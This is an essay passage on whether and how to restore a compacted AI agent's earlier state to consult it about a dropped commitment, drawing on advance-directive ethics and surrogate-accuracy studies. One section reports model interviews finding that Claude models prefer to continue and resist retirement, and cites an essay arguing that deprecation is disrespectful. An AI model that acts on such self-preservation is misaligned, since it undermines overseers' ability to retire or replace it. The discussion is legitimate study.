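If the archive wants the agent to judge the letters again, and not just follow a note, it has to restore a state in which the agent had read them. Whether this is possible depends on what the archive's software saved, which may be an older summary, a transcript, a transcript that the archive can run again on the same weights, or a checkpoint that also includes the agent's files and tools.

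### An older summary

The archive agent's four compactions have produced four summaries, and only the last is in its context. The other three may still be in a log. They can show when the commitment disappeared, and sometimes whether the agent gave it up or merely lost it. A line such as "decided after all to include the family's letters" records a change of mind. If one summary mentions the family and the next doesn't, nothing suggests that the agent reconsidered.

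Not every provider lets a developer read the summary. Anthropic's earlier documentation describes a summary returned as ordinary text, whereas OpenAI returns an encrypted item. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, when a developer requests compaction explicitly, the user's earlier messages stay word for word, while a single encrypted item replaces the agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. OpenAI's current guide says only that the compacted window can include some items from the previous one.

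Where that division holds, a developer could still read an instruction from the archive's owner, but not the agent's own resolution. The developer could start a new run from an old encrypted item and ask the model what it had resolved, but would have no text to check the answer against.

### A transcript to read

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a transcript of each session to a file on the user's machine, with separate entries for messages, tool calls and results. When a user asks it to summarise part of a conversation, the original messages stay in that file.

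Claude Code deletes its logs after 30 days by default. Willison (2025) found no way to turn the deletion off, but a setting can postpone it for 274 years. According to Anthropic's guide for developers building agents on the same software, the files also stay on the machine that made them. An agent that runs in a temporary container therefore leaves no transcript unless someone has arranged to copy it elsewhere. The provider may not have a copy either. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, Anthropic does not store what a customer sends for compaction once it has returned the response. Whether anyone can consult the earlier agent therefore often depends on a storage setting that someone chose, or left at its default, before any dispute arose.

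Even a complete transcript usually lacks the agent's reasoning, which recent models write out in a separate stretch of text before they answer. According to *Thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns this text in its raw form, though developers can request a summary written by a different model. By default, most of the company's recent models return only an encrypted copy, which the developer can send back with the next request. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the stored logs to read the model's reasoning and finding only a 600-character signature.

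For the archive, this could mean a transcript in which the agent reads a letter and then says it will leave the family's letters out, but its reason is in the encrypted block between those two steps. A reader can see the reason only if the agent also stated it in its visible output.

A transcript can also contain more than the agent had in context, because some systems save space by clearing old tool results without summarising them. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that runs on the server before the prompt reaches the model, so a developer's own copy may still contain results that were removed from the model's prompt. The method that Salle and colleagues tested keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output by default and replaces older output with a placeholder. If the archive's harness worked like that, the agent would have read 600,000 tokens of letters with about a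 fifteenth of them in context at any time. No past state would then contain all the letters, and the resolution would have rested partly on whatever the agent had written down about the cleared ones. An operator should check whether the harness cleared old results before treating the earlier agent as the one that knew the letters.

### Running the transcript again

An operator who only reads a transcript has to interpret it, as Margo's doctors would have to interpret a document. The operator can also re-instantiate the earlier state by giving the transcript to a model, which takes it as its own history and can answer a question about it.

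Earlier states seem easy to recover in coding agents. According to Vaughan (2026), a user of OpenAI's Codex can fork a session, which creates a copy with its own identifier and leaves the original transcript unchanged. The copy can start from an earlier message. Claude Code has a similar command.

But resuming a session may bring back the wrong agent. When Claude Code resumes a session that it has compacted, it loads the last summary, any messages that the last compaction left alone, and everything since. It does not reload the messages that the summary replaced. Someone who reopened the archive's session and asked about the family would be asking the later agent. Claude Code also lets users rewind to an earlier prompt, but Anthropic does not specify whether they can rewind past an automatic compaction. An operator can check with a command that displays what is taking up the context, and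 if the letters are missing, the earlier agent has not been recovered.

Developers who call the model directly have more control. Under Anthropic's earlier documentation, they could keep sending the full original history after a compaction, and the service would ignore everything before the summary. To run the earlier agent again, a developer would delete the summary and everything after it, then add a question at the end.

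The encrypted reasoning can be recovered this way, but only under conditions that tightened in 2026. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the service now checks whether each block of reasoning arrives with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If any of these have changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to let the service drop the affected reasoning. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since the end of August 2026 on four other models. It is meant to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train rival models, but it also affects re-instantiation. An exact copy of the old history should pass, but one trimmed to make room for later work will not.

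Small differences in set-up matter for the same reason. Claude Code doesn't restore every launch option when it resumes a session, so the operator may have to reconnect outside tools by hand. Resuming with a different set of tools counts as a change.

On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. If an unlinked account sends the transcript, the service drops the reasoning and responds without an error. Suppose the family's lawyer ran the archive's transcript from an unlinked account. The agent would answer fluently, and the lawyer couldn't tell from the answer that the reasoning behind the resolution was missing.

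Losing old reasoning seems to affect some models more than others. In one comparison, Salle and colleagues removed older reasoning from the history before each compaction. GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such fall. This differs from a replay, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model without its old reasoning is always a good stand-in for the model that had it.

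An exact replay can still turn out differently, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens, and in principle an operator could turn it down to remove most of the variation. Anthropic's recent models reject any change to it. Turning it down would not guarantee identical answers anyway, since computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

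$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1$$

A server that changes how it groups requests may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change how the result is rounded. The differences are normally tiny, but one can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and all the text that follows depends on that choice.

Because of this randomness, it matters where the operator restarts the agent. An agent restarted just before the resolution would have to decide again and might decide differently, which would tell the operator little about whether the original commitment stands. If it is restarted after the resolution, the commitment is already in its history, and the operator can ask about it.

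### A checkpoint with files and tools

Replaying a conversation restores what the agent had read and written, but not the files it was working on. Claude Code can restore some of those files. It takes a snapshot before each user prompt, keeps the 100 most recent, and lets the user restore the conversation, the files or both.

This timing works poorly for agents that work alone. If the archive gave its agent one prompt and let it run for days, there would be a single snapshot, from before the agent had opened any letters. Snapshots cover changes the agent made with its file-editing tools, but not changes it made with shell commands, nor most edits by subagents, the helper agents that do parts of its job. They don't normally cover changes made by people or other programs either. Claude Code deletes a session's snapshots about 30 days after the session last saved one.

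An operator who runs the agent in a virtual machine could avoid most of these gaps by saving the whole disk. But restoring a checkpoint can't undo a sent email, a web page that strangers have already copied, or a conversation in which the family gave its consent. The restored agent would know everything it knew when the checkpoint was saved, with no sign that time had passed since then.

Restoring only the conversation carries a different risk. A forked session has its own history but shares the original's files, so any edits it makes change those files. If the archive re-instantiated its agent in the working directory with its tools switched on, the agent might carry on with the job. The archive would do better to run it on a copy of the directory, with no access to the publishing system. A full checkpoint is necessary only if the earlier agent has to act or look something up. The conversation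 is enough for a question about letters already in its context.

### A saved history that the agent may never open

Operators might hope to avoid this by leaving the old transcript where the later agent can find it. Anthropic encourages this hope in its guide to Claude Code, noting that the original messages remain in the transcript after a summary, "so Claude can still reference the details".

In a similar experiment by Salle and colleagues, the harness saved the entire message history, including the system prompt and all tool results, to a file just before each compaction. The new summary gave the file's location, so in principle the agent had lost nothing. But when reproducing research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as they had with a summary alone. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, with its score falling from 0.38 to about 0.24.

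They ran each model twice on three papers, so each figure comes from only about six runs, and the fall for GPT-5.3-Codex may be partly due to chance. They also don't report how often the agents opened the file. The agents may have ignored it, or opened it and filled their context with old material. The file may also have held little that they needed, since on these tasks most of an agent's progress is already in its working files. The scores measure task performance, so they don't show whether a saved history would help an agent keep a rule.

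If the last explanation is right, the old transcript might help the archive agent, because the resolution left no trace in the working files and the transcript would contain something the agent lacks. But an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it looks for it. The archive agent might not, because its summary includes an instruction to publish the remaining letters, which seems complete.

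A stored state therefore can't affect what the agent does until somebody puts it in front of a model. Suppose the archive agent publishes the letters without reading the old transcript, which it could have retrieved with one command. An operator should not read this as a reversal of the agent's earlier resolution, because the agent hasn't reversed it, just as people don't revoke a will by forgetting which drawer they put it in.

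### When the model itself is gone

Recovering the earlier agent requires both the transcript and the model's weights, and for most commercial models the weights belong to the company that trained them.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of models that it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on older models, users' attachment to particular models and, most speculatively, the possibility that models have interests of their own. It said that keeping the weights avoids permanently ruling out future options. It also planned to interview models before retiring them.

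Anthropic's commitment to keep models' weights doesn't guarantee that customers can use them. Anthropic still retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number, and it has said only that it hopes to bring some back. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was retired just under four months after the announcement, exactly a year after the date in its name. The commitment also doesn't cover customers' transcripts, and the weights can't reproduce a particular agent without them.

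In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom argues that Anthropic should sometimes break the promise. If a model already in use turned out to be extremely capable at designing biological weapons, keeping its weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself out. He adds that if this situation is plausible enough, Anthropic should not have made the promise at all. A reader replied that Anthropic could keep such weights offline in a secure facility, perhaps with a date for deleting them. That would reduce the danger without removing it, but customers would be no more able to use the model than if it had been deleted. Haggstrom's exception would apply to few models, though, and anyone who had to delete a model for that reason would be unlikely to want to run it again to ask about a family's letters. For most operators, the model's retirement is a more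 likely obstacle.

After a model is retired, an outside user who still has the transcript can read it or run it on a newer model. The newer model would have the earlier agent's text but different dispositions, and perhaps none of its reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, can read the encrypted reasoning of earlier Opus models, but only Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read the reasoning that either of them produced. The newer model's answers are closest to substituted judgment. The user is then in much the same position as Margo's family, who have a document but can't ask its author. The dementia analogy therefore holds again for anyone whose model has retired, although it seemed to fail on this point.

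Operators who run a model with downloadable weights can avoid most of this by keeping the weights, the raw reasoning and the sampling settings for as long as they like. They are then solely responsible for preserving the copies.

### Choosing among several earlier states

If the records are good enough, several earlier states may be recoverable from the archive, and some will be more useful than others. Suppose the summaries were as follows.

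| State | Letters in context | What the context contains about the family |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the resolution | Yes | The resolution and the reasoning behind it |
| Just before the first compaction | Yes | The same, plus any second thoughts |
| After the first compaction | No | "Withhold one family's letters; a remark in one changes how the others read" |
| After the second | No | "Withhold one family's letters" |
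| After the third | No | "Publish the letters that remain after the exclusion" |
| After the fourth | No | "Publish the remaining letters" |

Dworkin's proviso, that the person did not change their mind while still in charge of their life, suggests how to choose among earlier states. Under it, the decision that counts is the last competent one, which need not be the first. Competence is the wrong cutoff for agents, because compaction usually leaves it intact. Compaction instead removes the material an agent would need to reconsider. A parallel rule would be to recover the last state that still held the grounds for the commitment.

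The rule is to use the last such state because the agent may have reconsidered. It might have made its resolution after 300,000 tokens, then found a letter near the end of the collection in which the same family asked for everything to be published. If it dropped the resolution then, with all the correspondence in view, it really did change its mind, and an operator who restored the state in which it made the resolution would be reviving a decision the agent had already reversed.

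The grounds matter because an agent that retains only its conclusion can't reconsider it. After the second compaction, the agent knows that it is withholding the letters but not why. It could repeat or drop the commitment, but it couldn't tell whether the reason still applied. If it dropped the commitment just to finish the job sooner, that would be weak evidence of what it would have done if it could still read the letters. Dworkin similarly requires a past decision to have been made with the patient's present circumstances in mind.

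Some commitments have grounds that take little text to record. If the agent withheld the letters because the family had refused permission, a summary could preserve the whole reason in one line. The right state might then be a much later one, after the second or third compaction, when the agent knew more about the job. An agent can also regain grounds it has lost. If it reopened the family's letters during the third stretch of work, it would have had its grounds again, so the operator should look for the last such point in the transcript instead of going straight to the first compaction.

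The last state before compaction seems the better default, but the agent may have been least able to use what it had at that point, because its context was fullest and models tend to reason worse as the context grows. If the visible transcript shows no sign of second thoughts, the operator could start from an earlier point with less text in it. However, the agent may have reconsidered after that point in reasoning that nobody can read. An operator who suspects that length is the problem can consult an earlier state as well as the last one, though the two may give different answers.

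The rule only determines which state to consult. An earlier state may seem an odd choice, because it predates the later work and any consent the family may have given in the meantime. But the operator can tell that agent what has happened since, and the archive doesn't have to follow its answer.

For the archive agent, the grounds were a remark in one letter and its effect on thirty others, so no summary in the table contains them. Unless the agent reread the correspondence later, the state to recover is the one just before the first compaction. That state will fit in the context window because it did before. If the harness compacts at 90% of a 1,000,000-token window, 100,000 tokens remain for a question and an account of what has happened since. The 550,000 tokens of current work won't fit in that space, and cutting the letters to make room would risk the agent's reasoning, so the archive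 will have to describe the later work briefly.

If that state is gone, the archive can still give the letters to a fresh run of the same model and ask whether to publish them. The answer may be well informed, but the fresh run never made the resolution and could miss the remark that the earlier agent noticed. Its answer would be a new decision about the letters and would not be evidence of whether the earlier agent had changed its mind.

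## Consulting the earlier agent and interpreting its answer

Suppose the archive has restored its agent to the state just before the first compaction, with every letter in context and room for about 100,000 more tokens. The archive can tell the agent what has happened since and ask whether to go on withholding the family's letters. Doctors can't consult the earlier Margo in this way, and one of the best-known objections to following her directive depends on that.

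### Deciding without the facts

The objection comes from the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, who argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. One of her reasons, according to Dale's *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* (2021), is that Margo signed without knowing what her life with dementia would be like. Dresser thinks carrying out such a poorly informed preference does not respect the patient's autonomy.

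Dale, who sides with Dworkin, replies that people often make decisions without knowing the outcome, and that it would be paternalistic to set their decisions aside for that reason. Dale adds that the objection assumes Margo would have written a different directive if she had known more. She may well have known that people with dementia can be happy, and refused treatment anyway because she cared more about her critical interests than about how pleasant her last years would be.

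The first reply is little help to an operator because it is a defense of a person's right to make uninformed decisions about their own life, and the archive agent's resolution concerns other people's letters. If the resolution matters mainly as evidence about whether to publish, missing facts make it worse evidence. The second reply depends on what Margo would have signed if she had known more, which nobody can find out. The archive can get much closer to an answer for its agent by giving it the missing facts and asking.

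Those facts are also easier to supply. The archive agent had read the letters but could not know whether the family would later consent, or whether a newspaper would print the awkward remark first. A one-page briefing can cover such facts. Margo did not know what living with dementia is like, and a briefing might not have given her that understanding even if somebody could have asked her again.

### How accurately other people guess

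When doctors can't ask the patient, they usually ask the family. Most American states tell surrogates to choose as the patient would have chosen, and researchers have tried to measure how well surrogates do this. The ideal test would compare a surrogate's choice with what the patient wants while incapacitated, but researchers can't find that out. So most studies describe a hypothetical illness to patients who are still competent, ask what treatment they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers.

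In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarize their 2006 systematic review of 16 studies, which covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, which reports the same review, gives their accuracy as 79% for scenarios involving the patient's current health and 58% for those involving dementia. A coin toss between accepting and refusing treatment would be right 50% of the time.

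The usual remedies, letting patients choose their surrogates and having them discuss their wishes beforehand, did not seem to make surrogates more accurate. Several studies found that physicians did even worse. Later evidence is more mixed. A 2024 review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It includes a 1997 study in which surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values predicted better than those who had not. But *I Wish I Knew*, from 2025, concludes that such planning does not easily improve accuracy.

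Even these percentages can flatter surrogates. In a study of imagined strokes, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted their choices with 96% accuracy. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so anyone who guessed "yes" every time would have been right in 97.5% of cases. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$. Surrogates also said "yes" 195 times, which gives

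$$p_e=0.975^2+0.025^2\approx 0.951,\qquad \kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.96-0.951}{1-0.951}\approx 0.18$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The surrogates knew what most people want but showed little sign of knowing which patients wanted something else.

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether doctors could predict a patient's wishes as well without the family. They wrote a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. They suspected that these scenarios were easier than average. They expected a refined version, using facts such as the patient's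 age and religion, to be more accurate than relatives.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using such predictors. The other five said they had decided according to the patient's best interests and had not tried to predict the patient's choice. Many surrogates thought they should keep control of the decision, and some worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

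Some bioethicists have proposed a personalised predictor, a language model trained on the patient's own writings. In principle it could identify the exceptions that a survey misses. But few people write much about ventilators, and what they write for friends or the public may be a poor guide to what they would want in a hospital. The model would also be trained on things written before the illness, so Dresser's objection would apply to it as much as to a directive. Even if the model were accurate, its output would still be substituted judgment, because the patient never made the decision.

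Re-instantiation has an advantage over all of these methods because it doesn't require a model of the agent. An operator can run the same weights on the same text that led to the resolution. This doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, though. The operator could restart an agent just before each of many past decisions and count how often it decides the same way, which would give a figure comparable to the surrogates' 68%. No such figures seem to have been published for compacted agents.

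### Old answers and new ones

An operator can consult the earlier agent with or without telling it what has happened since. If the operator tells it nothing new, it will most likely repeat the resolution already in its history. That adds little to the transcript, just as reading Margo's directive aloud would add little to the document.

Even without a briefing, the earlier agent may be able to clarify the resolution by explaining whether it was following an order, which letters it meant, and whether it intended to withhold them permanently or only until somebody had asked the family. A written directive often leaves questions like these open, and a surrogate has to guess the answers.

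If the operator does brief the agent, its answer is a new judgment, because no agent in the original job had both read all the letters and known about the family's consent. Dworkin's test looks for an actual past decision made with the present circumstances in mind, so it doesn't fit this answer well. The agent has actually made the decision, but it made it today, based on a briefing somebody else wrote.

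Whoever writes the briefing can therefore influence the answer, and experiments with language models suggest that the influence can be large. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, studied how some Claude models drift into spiritual language when left to talk freely. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 5% of conversations between two copies of the model but in 98% of monologues by a single copy. The weights were the same, so anyone who tried only one set-up would have misjudged the model.

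Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) asked models about topics such as purpose in life and self-acceptance, using prompts that differed in wording but not in meaning. The answers were generally inconsistent across wordings, though they did not vary purely at random. The study also found robust correlations between models' stated preferences and their choices, at least for some models under some conditions. A model's stated preferences can therefore be informative, but its answer to only one wording of a question is weak evidence of what it prefers.

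The archive agent may be harder to sway than these results suggest. Questions about a model's purpose in life have no agreed answer that a model could check its own against. The archive agent can check its answer against the letters. A slanted briefing can't change their contents, but it could change how much the agent thinks those contents still matter.

### How to put the question

Before anyone runs the agent, the archive should write down the question, the state it will restore, the number of runs, and how it will classify answers that are neither "withhold" nor "publish". An operator who decides these things along the way can keep asking until the agent gives the answer the operator wants. If an agent would say "publish" in only 20% of runs, the chance of hearing it at least once in ten tries is

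$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

The wording also determines which decision the answer is about. "Did you intend to withhold these letters permanently?" is about the old decision, while "Should the archive publish these letters now?" calls for a new one. An agent could sensibly say yes to both, so an operator who wants to know both should ask each question and keep the answers separate.

Before telling the earlier agent anything new, it helps to ask what would change its mind. Suppose it replies that it would publish if the family saw the remark and agreed, and the archive already has an email in which they confirm both. The agent committed to that condition without knowing it had been met, so the briefing could not have pushed it towards that answer. People can put conditions in a living will too, but they have to think of them unprompted, years ahead.

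The briefing should include every later fact that bears on the decision, whichever side it supports, and quote documents where possible. It should explain that the agent is an earlier state, that work continued after it, and what the archive will do with its answer. Otherwise the agent may assume that no time has passed, or treat the question as an exercise. The operator should leave out any hint of which answer would be convenient. The briefing should go at the end of the restored history, since changing the earlier part could make the agent lose its old reasoning.

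The later agent knows the most about the recent work, but it knows the earlier work only from the summary that left out the family, so a briefing it wrote might have the same gap. It would be better for the briefing to come from a person with no stake in the publication date, or from two people who want different outcomes and can agree on a text.

The archive should then prepare at least one more version of the briefing, with the same facts in different words and the order of the options swapped. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has cautioned that test results can change with the order of the answers, or with whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. Anthropic was discussing safety tests, but the archive's question has the same weakness.

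Each version needs several runs because the agent's output is partly random. Every run should start from a new copy of the restored state. If the operator repeated the question within one conversation, the agent would see its previous answer and might stick to it or take the repetition as a sign that the answer was wrong.

Surrogates in the stroke study looked accurate because almost everyone gave the same answer. An agent might likewise say "withhold" about any private letter it is asked to reconsider. The archive can also check for this by asking the agent about a few other families' letters that nobody thinks should be withheld. If the agent says "withhold" for those too, its answer about the disputed letters reveals little about them in particular.

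The agent should also give its reasons, which are often more useful than the verdict. If it cites a remark in one letter as changing the meaning of thirty others, a reader can check that letter. A stated reason may not be what produced the answer, but a reader can still judge whether it is a good one.

Finally, the archive should keep the full text of every briefing and every run, including any it disregards, along with the model's version and settings. A tally is not enough. Anima Labs, a research group that interviews language models about their own prospects, warns that reducing a model's variable behaviour to a few metrics can mislead, because nobody knows in advance which part of the behaviour will matter.

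### Twenty runs under two briefings

Suppose that the family's eldest daughter wrote to the archive during the third stretch of work and said, "We have no objection to the collection going online." One briefing quotes her sentence, and the other says that the family has approved publication. The archive runs the agent ten times with each briefing. The results below are invented.

| Briefing | Withhold | Publish |
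|---|---|---|
| Quotes the daughter's sentence | 9 | 1 |
| Says the family has approved | 4 | 6 |

The difference looks large, but there are only twenty runs. Fisher's exact test is a standard way to ask how surprising such a table would be if the wording made no difference. In that case the 13 "withhold" answers would have fallen among the 20 runs by luck. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten runs come under the first briefing. In 5,005 of them, that briefing gets nine of the "withhold" answers, and in 286 it gets ten. Results equally lopsided in favour of the second briefing are just as common, so the chance of a split at least this uneven is

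$$p=\frac{2\times(5005+286)}{184756}\approx 0.057$$

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this figure is below 0.05, so the runs suggest, but don't establish, that the wording affects the answer. If the archive had planned twenty runs under each briefing and got the same proportions, 18 and 8, the figure would have been about 0.002, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. The archive should choose the larger number at the outset, because adding runs only when the first batch is inconclusive makes a false alarm more likely.

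Adding the two rows together and reporting that the agent favours withholding by 13 to 7 would be a mistake, because that total depends on how many runs the archive gave each briefing. With thirty runs under the second briefing and ten under the first, the same rates would produce 21 votes to withhold and 19 to publish. More runs also can't correct a slanted briefing, because they would only measure the effect of the slant more precisely.

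The agent's reasons would probably help more. In the nine runs that favoured withholding after reading the quotation, the agent might point out that the daughter was talking about the collection as a whole and may not know about the remark. The second briefing gives the agent no grounds for this doubt, because whoever wrote it had already decided what the email meant. If so, the two briefings did not contain the same facts, because the paraphrase dropped an important detail, much as the summaries had. The archive should then rely on the runs that used the original words. Better still, it could ask the daughter whether she knows about the remark, which would help more than further runs.

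### When asking is worth the cost

Consulting an earlier agent takes money and time, and most of an agent's decisions don't deserve it. A simple rule is to ask when

$$p\times q\times L>c$$

Here $p$ is now the chance that compaction dropped a commitment, $q$ is the chance that asking would then change what the operator does, $L$ is the loss that the change would avoid, and $c$ is the cost of asking.

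As an illustration, let $p$ be 0.36, close to the share of limits that a single summary lost in the coding sessions Salle and colleagues studied. Let $q$ be 0.5, $L$ be 2,000 dollars and $c$ be 6 dollars. The expected gain is $0.36\times0.5\times2000=360$ dollars, sixty times the cost. Asking would break even at a loss of $6/(0.36\times0.5)$, or about 33 dollars.

If $6 pays for only one run, the twenty runs in the example would cost $120, and the break-even loss would rise to about $667, still a third of the assumed loss. An operator with less at stake could start by reading the transcript, which may cost almost nothing. If the commitment is still in the latest summary, the operator may not need to ask the earlier agent. If it is missing, $p$ becomes 1, and the expected gain from asking rises from $360 to $1,000.

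People are most likely to get $q$ wrong. An archive that intends to publish whatever the agent says has a $q$ of zero and would be paying for the appearance of consultation. The formula also assumes that any change of plan is an improvement, which is doubtful if a briefing can steer the answer. Suppose that a fraction $e$ of the changes are mistakes, each costing as much as a good change would save. The rule becomes

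$$p\times q\times(1-2e)\times L>c$$

With the same numbers, the expected gain falls from $360 to $180 if a quarter of the changes are mistakes. If half are mistakes, the gain is zero, so asking is not worth paying for. Careful briefing lowers $e$, so it is worth the expense when the stakes are high.

The loss $L$ should include harm to everyone affected. If the archive counted only its own expenses, $L$ might be no more than the cost of taking down a web page, even though the family would still have to live with strangers having read the letters.

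### Interviews with retiring models

The nearest real practice is Anthropic's programme of interviewing its models about their retirement. When Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, it promised to ask each model about its development and use, record its answers, and take particular care to document any preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

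Anthropic had already piloted the interviews with Claude Sonnet 3.6, which expressed generally neutral feelings about being retired. The model asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more help to users who had grown attached to a particular model. Anthropic responded by writing a standard protocol and publishing a trial support page for those users.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model asked to keep exploring subjects it cared about and to share its writing outside conversations with users. The interviewers suggested a blog, and it agreed enthusiastically. Anthropic set up a newsletter in which the model would publish weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review and post the essays but don't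 edit them, and the company has set a high bar for vetoing any. Anthropic also kept Opus 3 available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, though it has not promised to do the same for other models.

The newsletter shows how an interviewer can shape a preference while trying to honour it. The model expressed a general wish, and Anthropic's staff proposed the form it took. That doesn't seem improper when the result is a blog. But an archive's operator could shape a preference by accident, if the agent expressed some unease about a letter and the operator turned that into a specific proposal for the agent to accept. The record should therefore show what the agent said unprompted and what the operator suggested.

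Anthropic calls the interviews an imperfect way to learn what a model prefers. It warns that the context, how much the model believes the interview is legitimate, and how much it trusts the company can all bias the answers. In *Fable and Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, similarly warns Anthropic against assuming that a model shows its true self when it talks to Anthropic's staff in what is obviously a welfare assessment. He adds that Claude Mythos Preview told the company's welfare team that its assessments could not be trusted.

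Outside interviewers have reported stronger feelings. *Still Alive*, Anima Labs' collection of 630 interviews with 14 Claude models about the prospect of their retirement, reports that all current Claude models prefer to continue and are averse to ending, and that this held across interviewers with radically different dispositions. Changing the interviewer is a good check, for the same reason that the archive should use more than one briefing, but it can't rule out an influence that all the interviews share, such as the subject itself. A model asked about its own ending may produce the kind of thing people write about theirs.

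Starlight's *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (November 2026) sets out the lab's case against retiring models. She argues that many Claude models, especially older ones, are so averse to retirement that retiring them is an act of disrespect. According to the lab's data, newer models are significantly less averse, but she suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company in ways that damage them. She describes the essay as unfinished and says that the lab's founders had not reviewed that version before she published it.

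Her suspicion is hard to test by interview, because a model that has stopped minding retirement and a model that has learned not to object to it could give identical answers. The same trend would also appear if training had produced models with different preferences. An operator who consults an agent from before a compaction avoids this difficulty, because the earlier and later agents have the same weights, so any difference between them must come from their contexts or from chance.

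In an essay on retirement, Anima Labs also argues that restoring a model brings back less than it seems to. The lab accepts that saved weights make it possible to run the model again, but says the relationships and communities around it will have dissolved or moved on, so the model returns as a newcomer with the same weights. An earlier agent keeps more of its past because it returns with its transcript, but the people it dealt with will also have moved on. If the archive agent had been writing to the family before the first compaction, the restored agent would expect a reply to a message they had answered weeks ago.

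In these interviews, models answer questions about their own future, and none of the interviews involves restoring a particular agent to an earlier point in its work. They provide good evidence that context can shape what a model says when asked about its preferences, but none about how far a briefing could sway an agent that can still check it against 600,000 tokens of letters.

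## When recovering the earlier state settles the matter

An archive that can restore lost text may not need to consult the earlier agent. It can give the text to the later agent, which is doing the job now, and let that agent decide whether to keep the commitment. If this works, nobody has to rank one agent above the other, so the dispute between Dworkin and his critics doesn't arise.

The case for this remedy starts from why people rely on advance directives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doctors normally defer to the patient, and someone else decides only if the patient lacks the capacity to do so when the decision is due. Margo's doctors use her directive because they can't ask a competent Margo. If a drug could restore her competence for an afternoon, they would ask her, and her answer would replace the directive. Dworkin could accept this, since he lets a past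 decision bind only if the person did not change their mind while still in charge of their life. An agent that can recover its lost text in seconds seems to be in the same position as Margo with the drug. On this argument, precedent autonomy is needed only when the person can't be restored to competence and asked.

### Restoring capacity before deciding

English law follows the same order. Under the *Mental Capacity Act* (2005), which covers England and Wales, nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision until "all practicable steps" to help them make it have failed. People can decide if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate their choice. They can rely on a simplified explanation, and they need to retain the information only for a short time, so a patient who will forget the conversation by evening can still make a valid decision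 at noon.

If the patient still can't decide, whoever decides for them must consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, and when. The Act doesn't generally require waiting, but it would be hard to justify making a decision on Tuesday that could wait until the patient recovers on Thursday.

The Act also treats written refusals of treatment as a fallback for when the patient can't answer. An advance decision does not apply while the patient has the capacity to accept or refuse the treatment, and a patient with capacity can withdraw it at any time without putting anything in writing. It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that the patient didn't anticipate some circumstance that would have affected the decision. When it does apply, it has the same effect as a decision the patient made, with capacity, when the question arose.

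The Act doesn't cover software, but its definition of incapacity is useful here. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to decide. Someone who can't decide because a page is missing from the file has no such impairment, and it would be odd to appoint a surrogate instead of giving them the page. Most compacted agents are in a similar position, judging by the experiments in which restoring a lost rule restored the agent's compliance.

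The Act also lets doctors keep a patient alive while a court decides whether an apparent refusal is valid. They can stop treatment later if the refusal turns out to be valid, but they can't reverse a death. An archive has the same reason to keep the letters offline while it restores the agent's information, because it can publish them next week but can't make readers forget them. The agent doesn't deteriorate while it waits.

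### Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness

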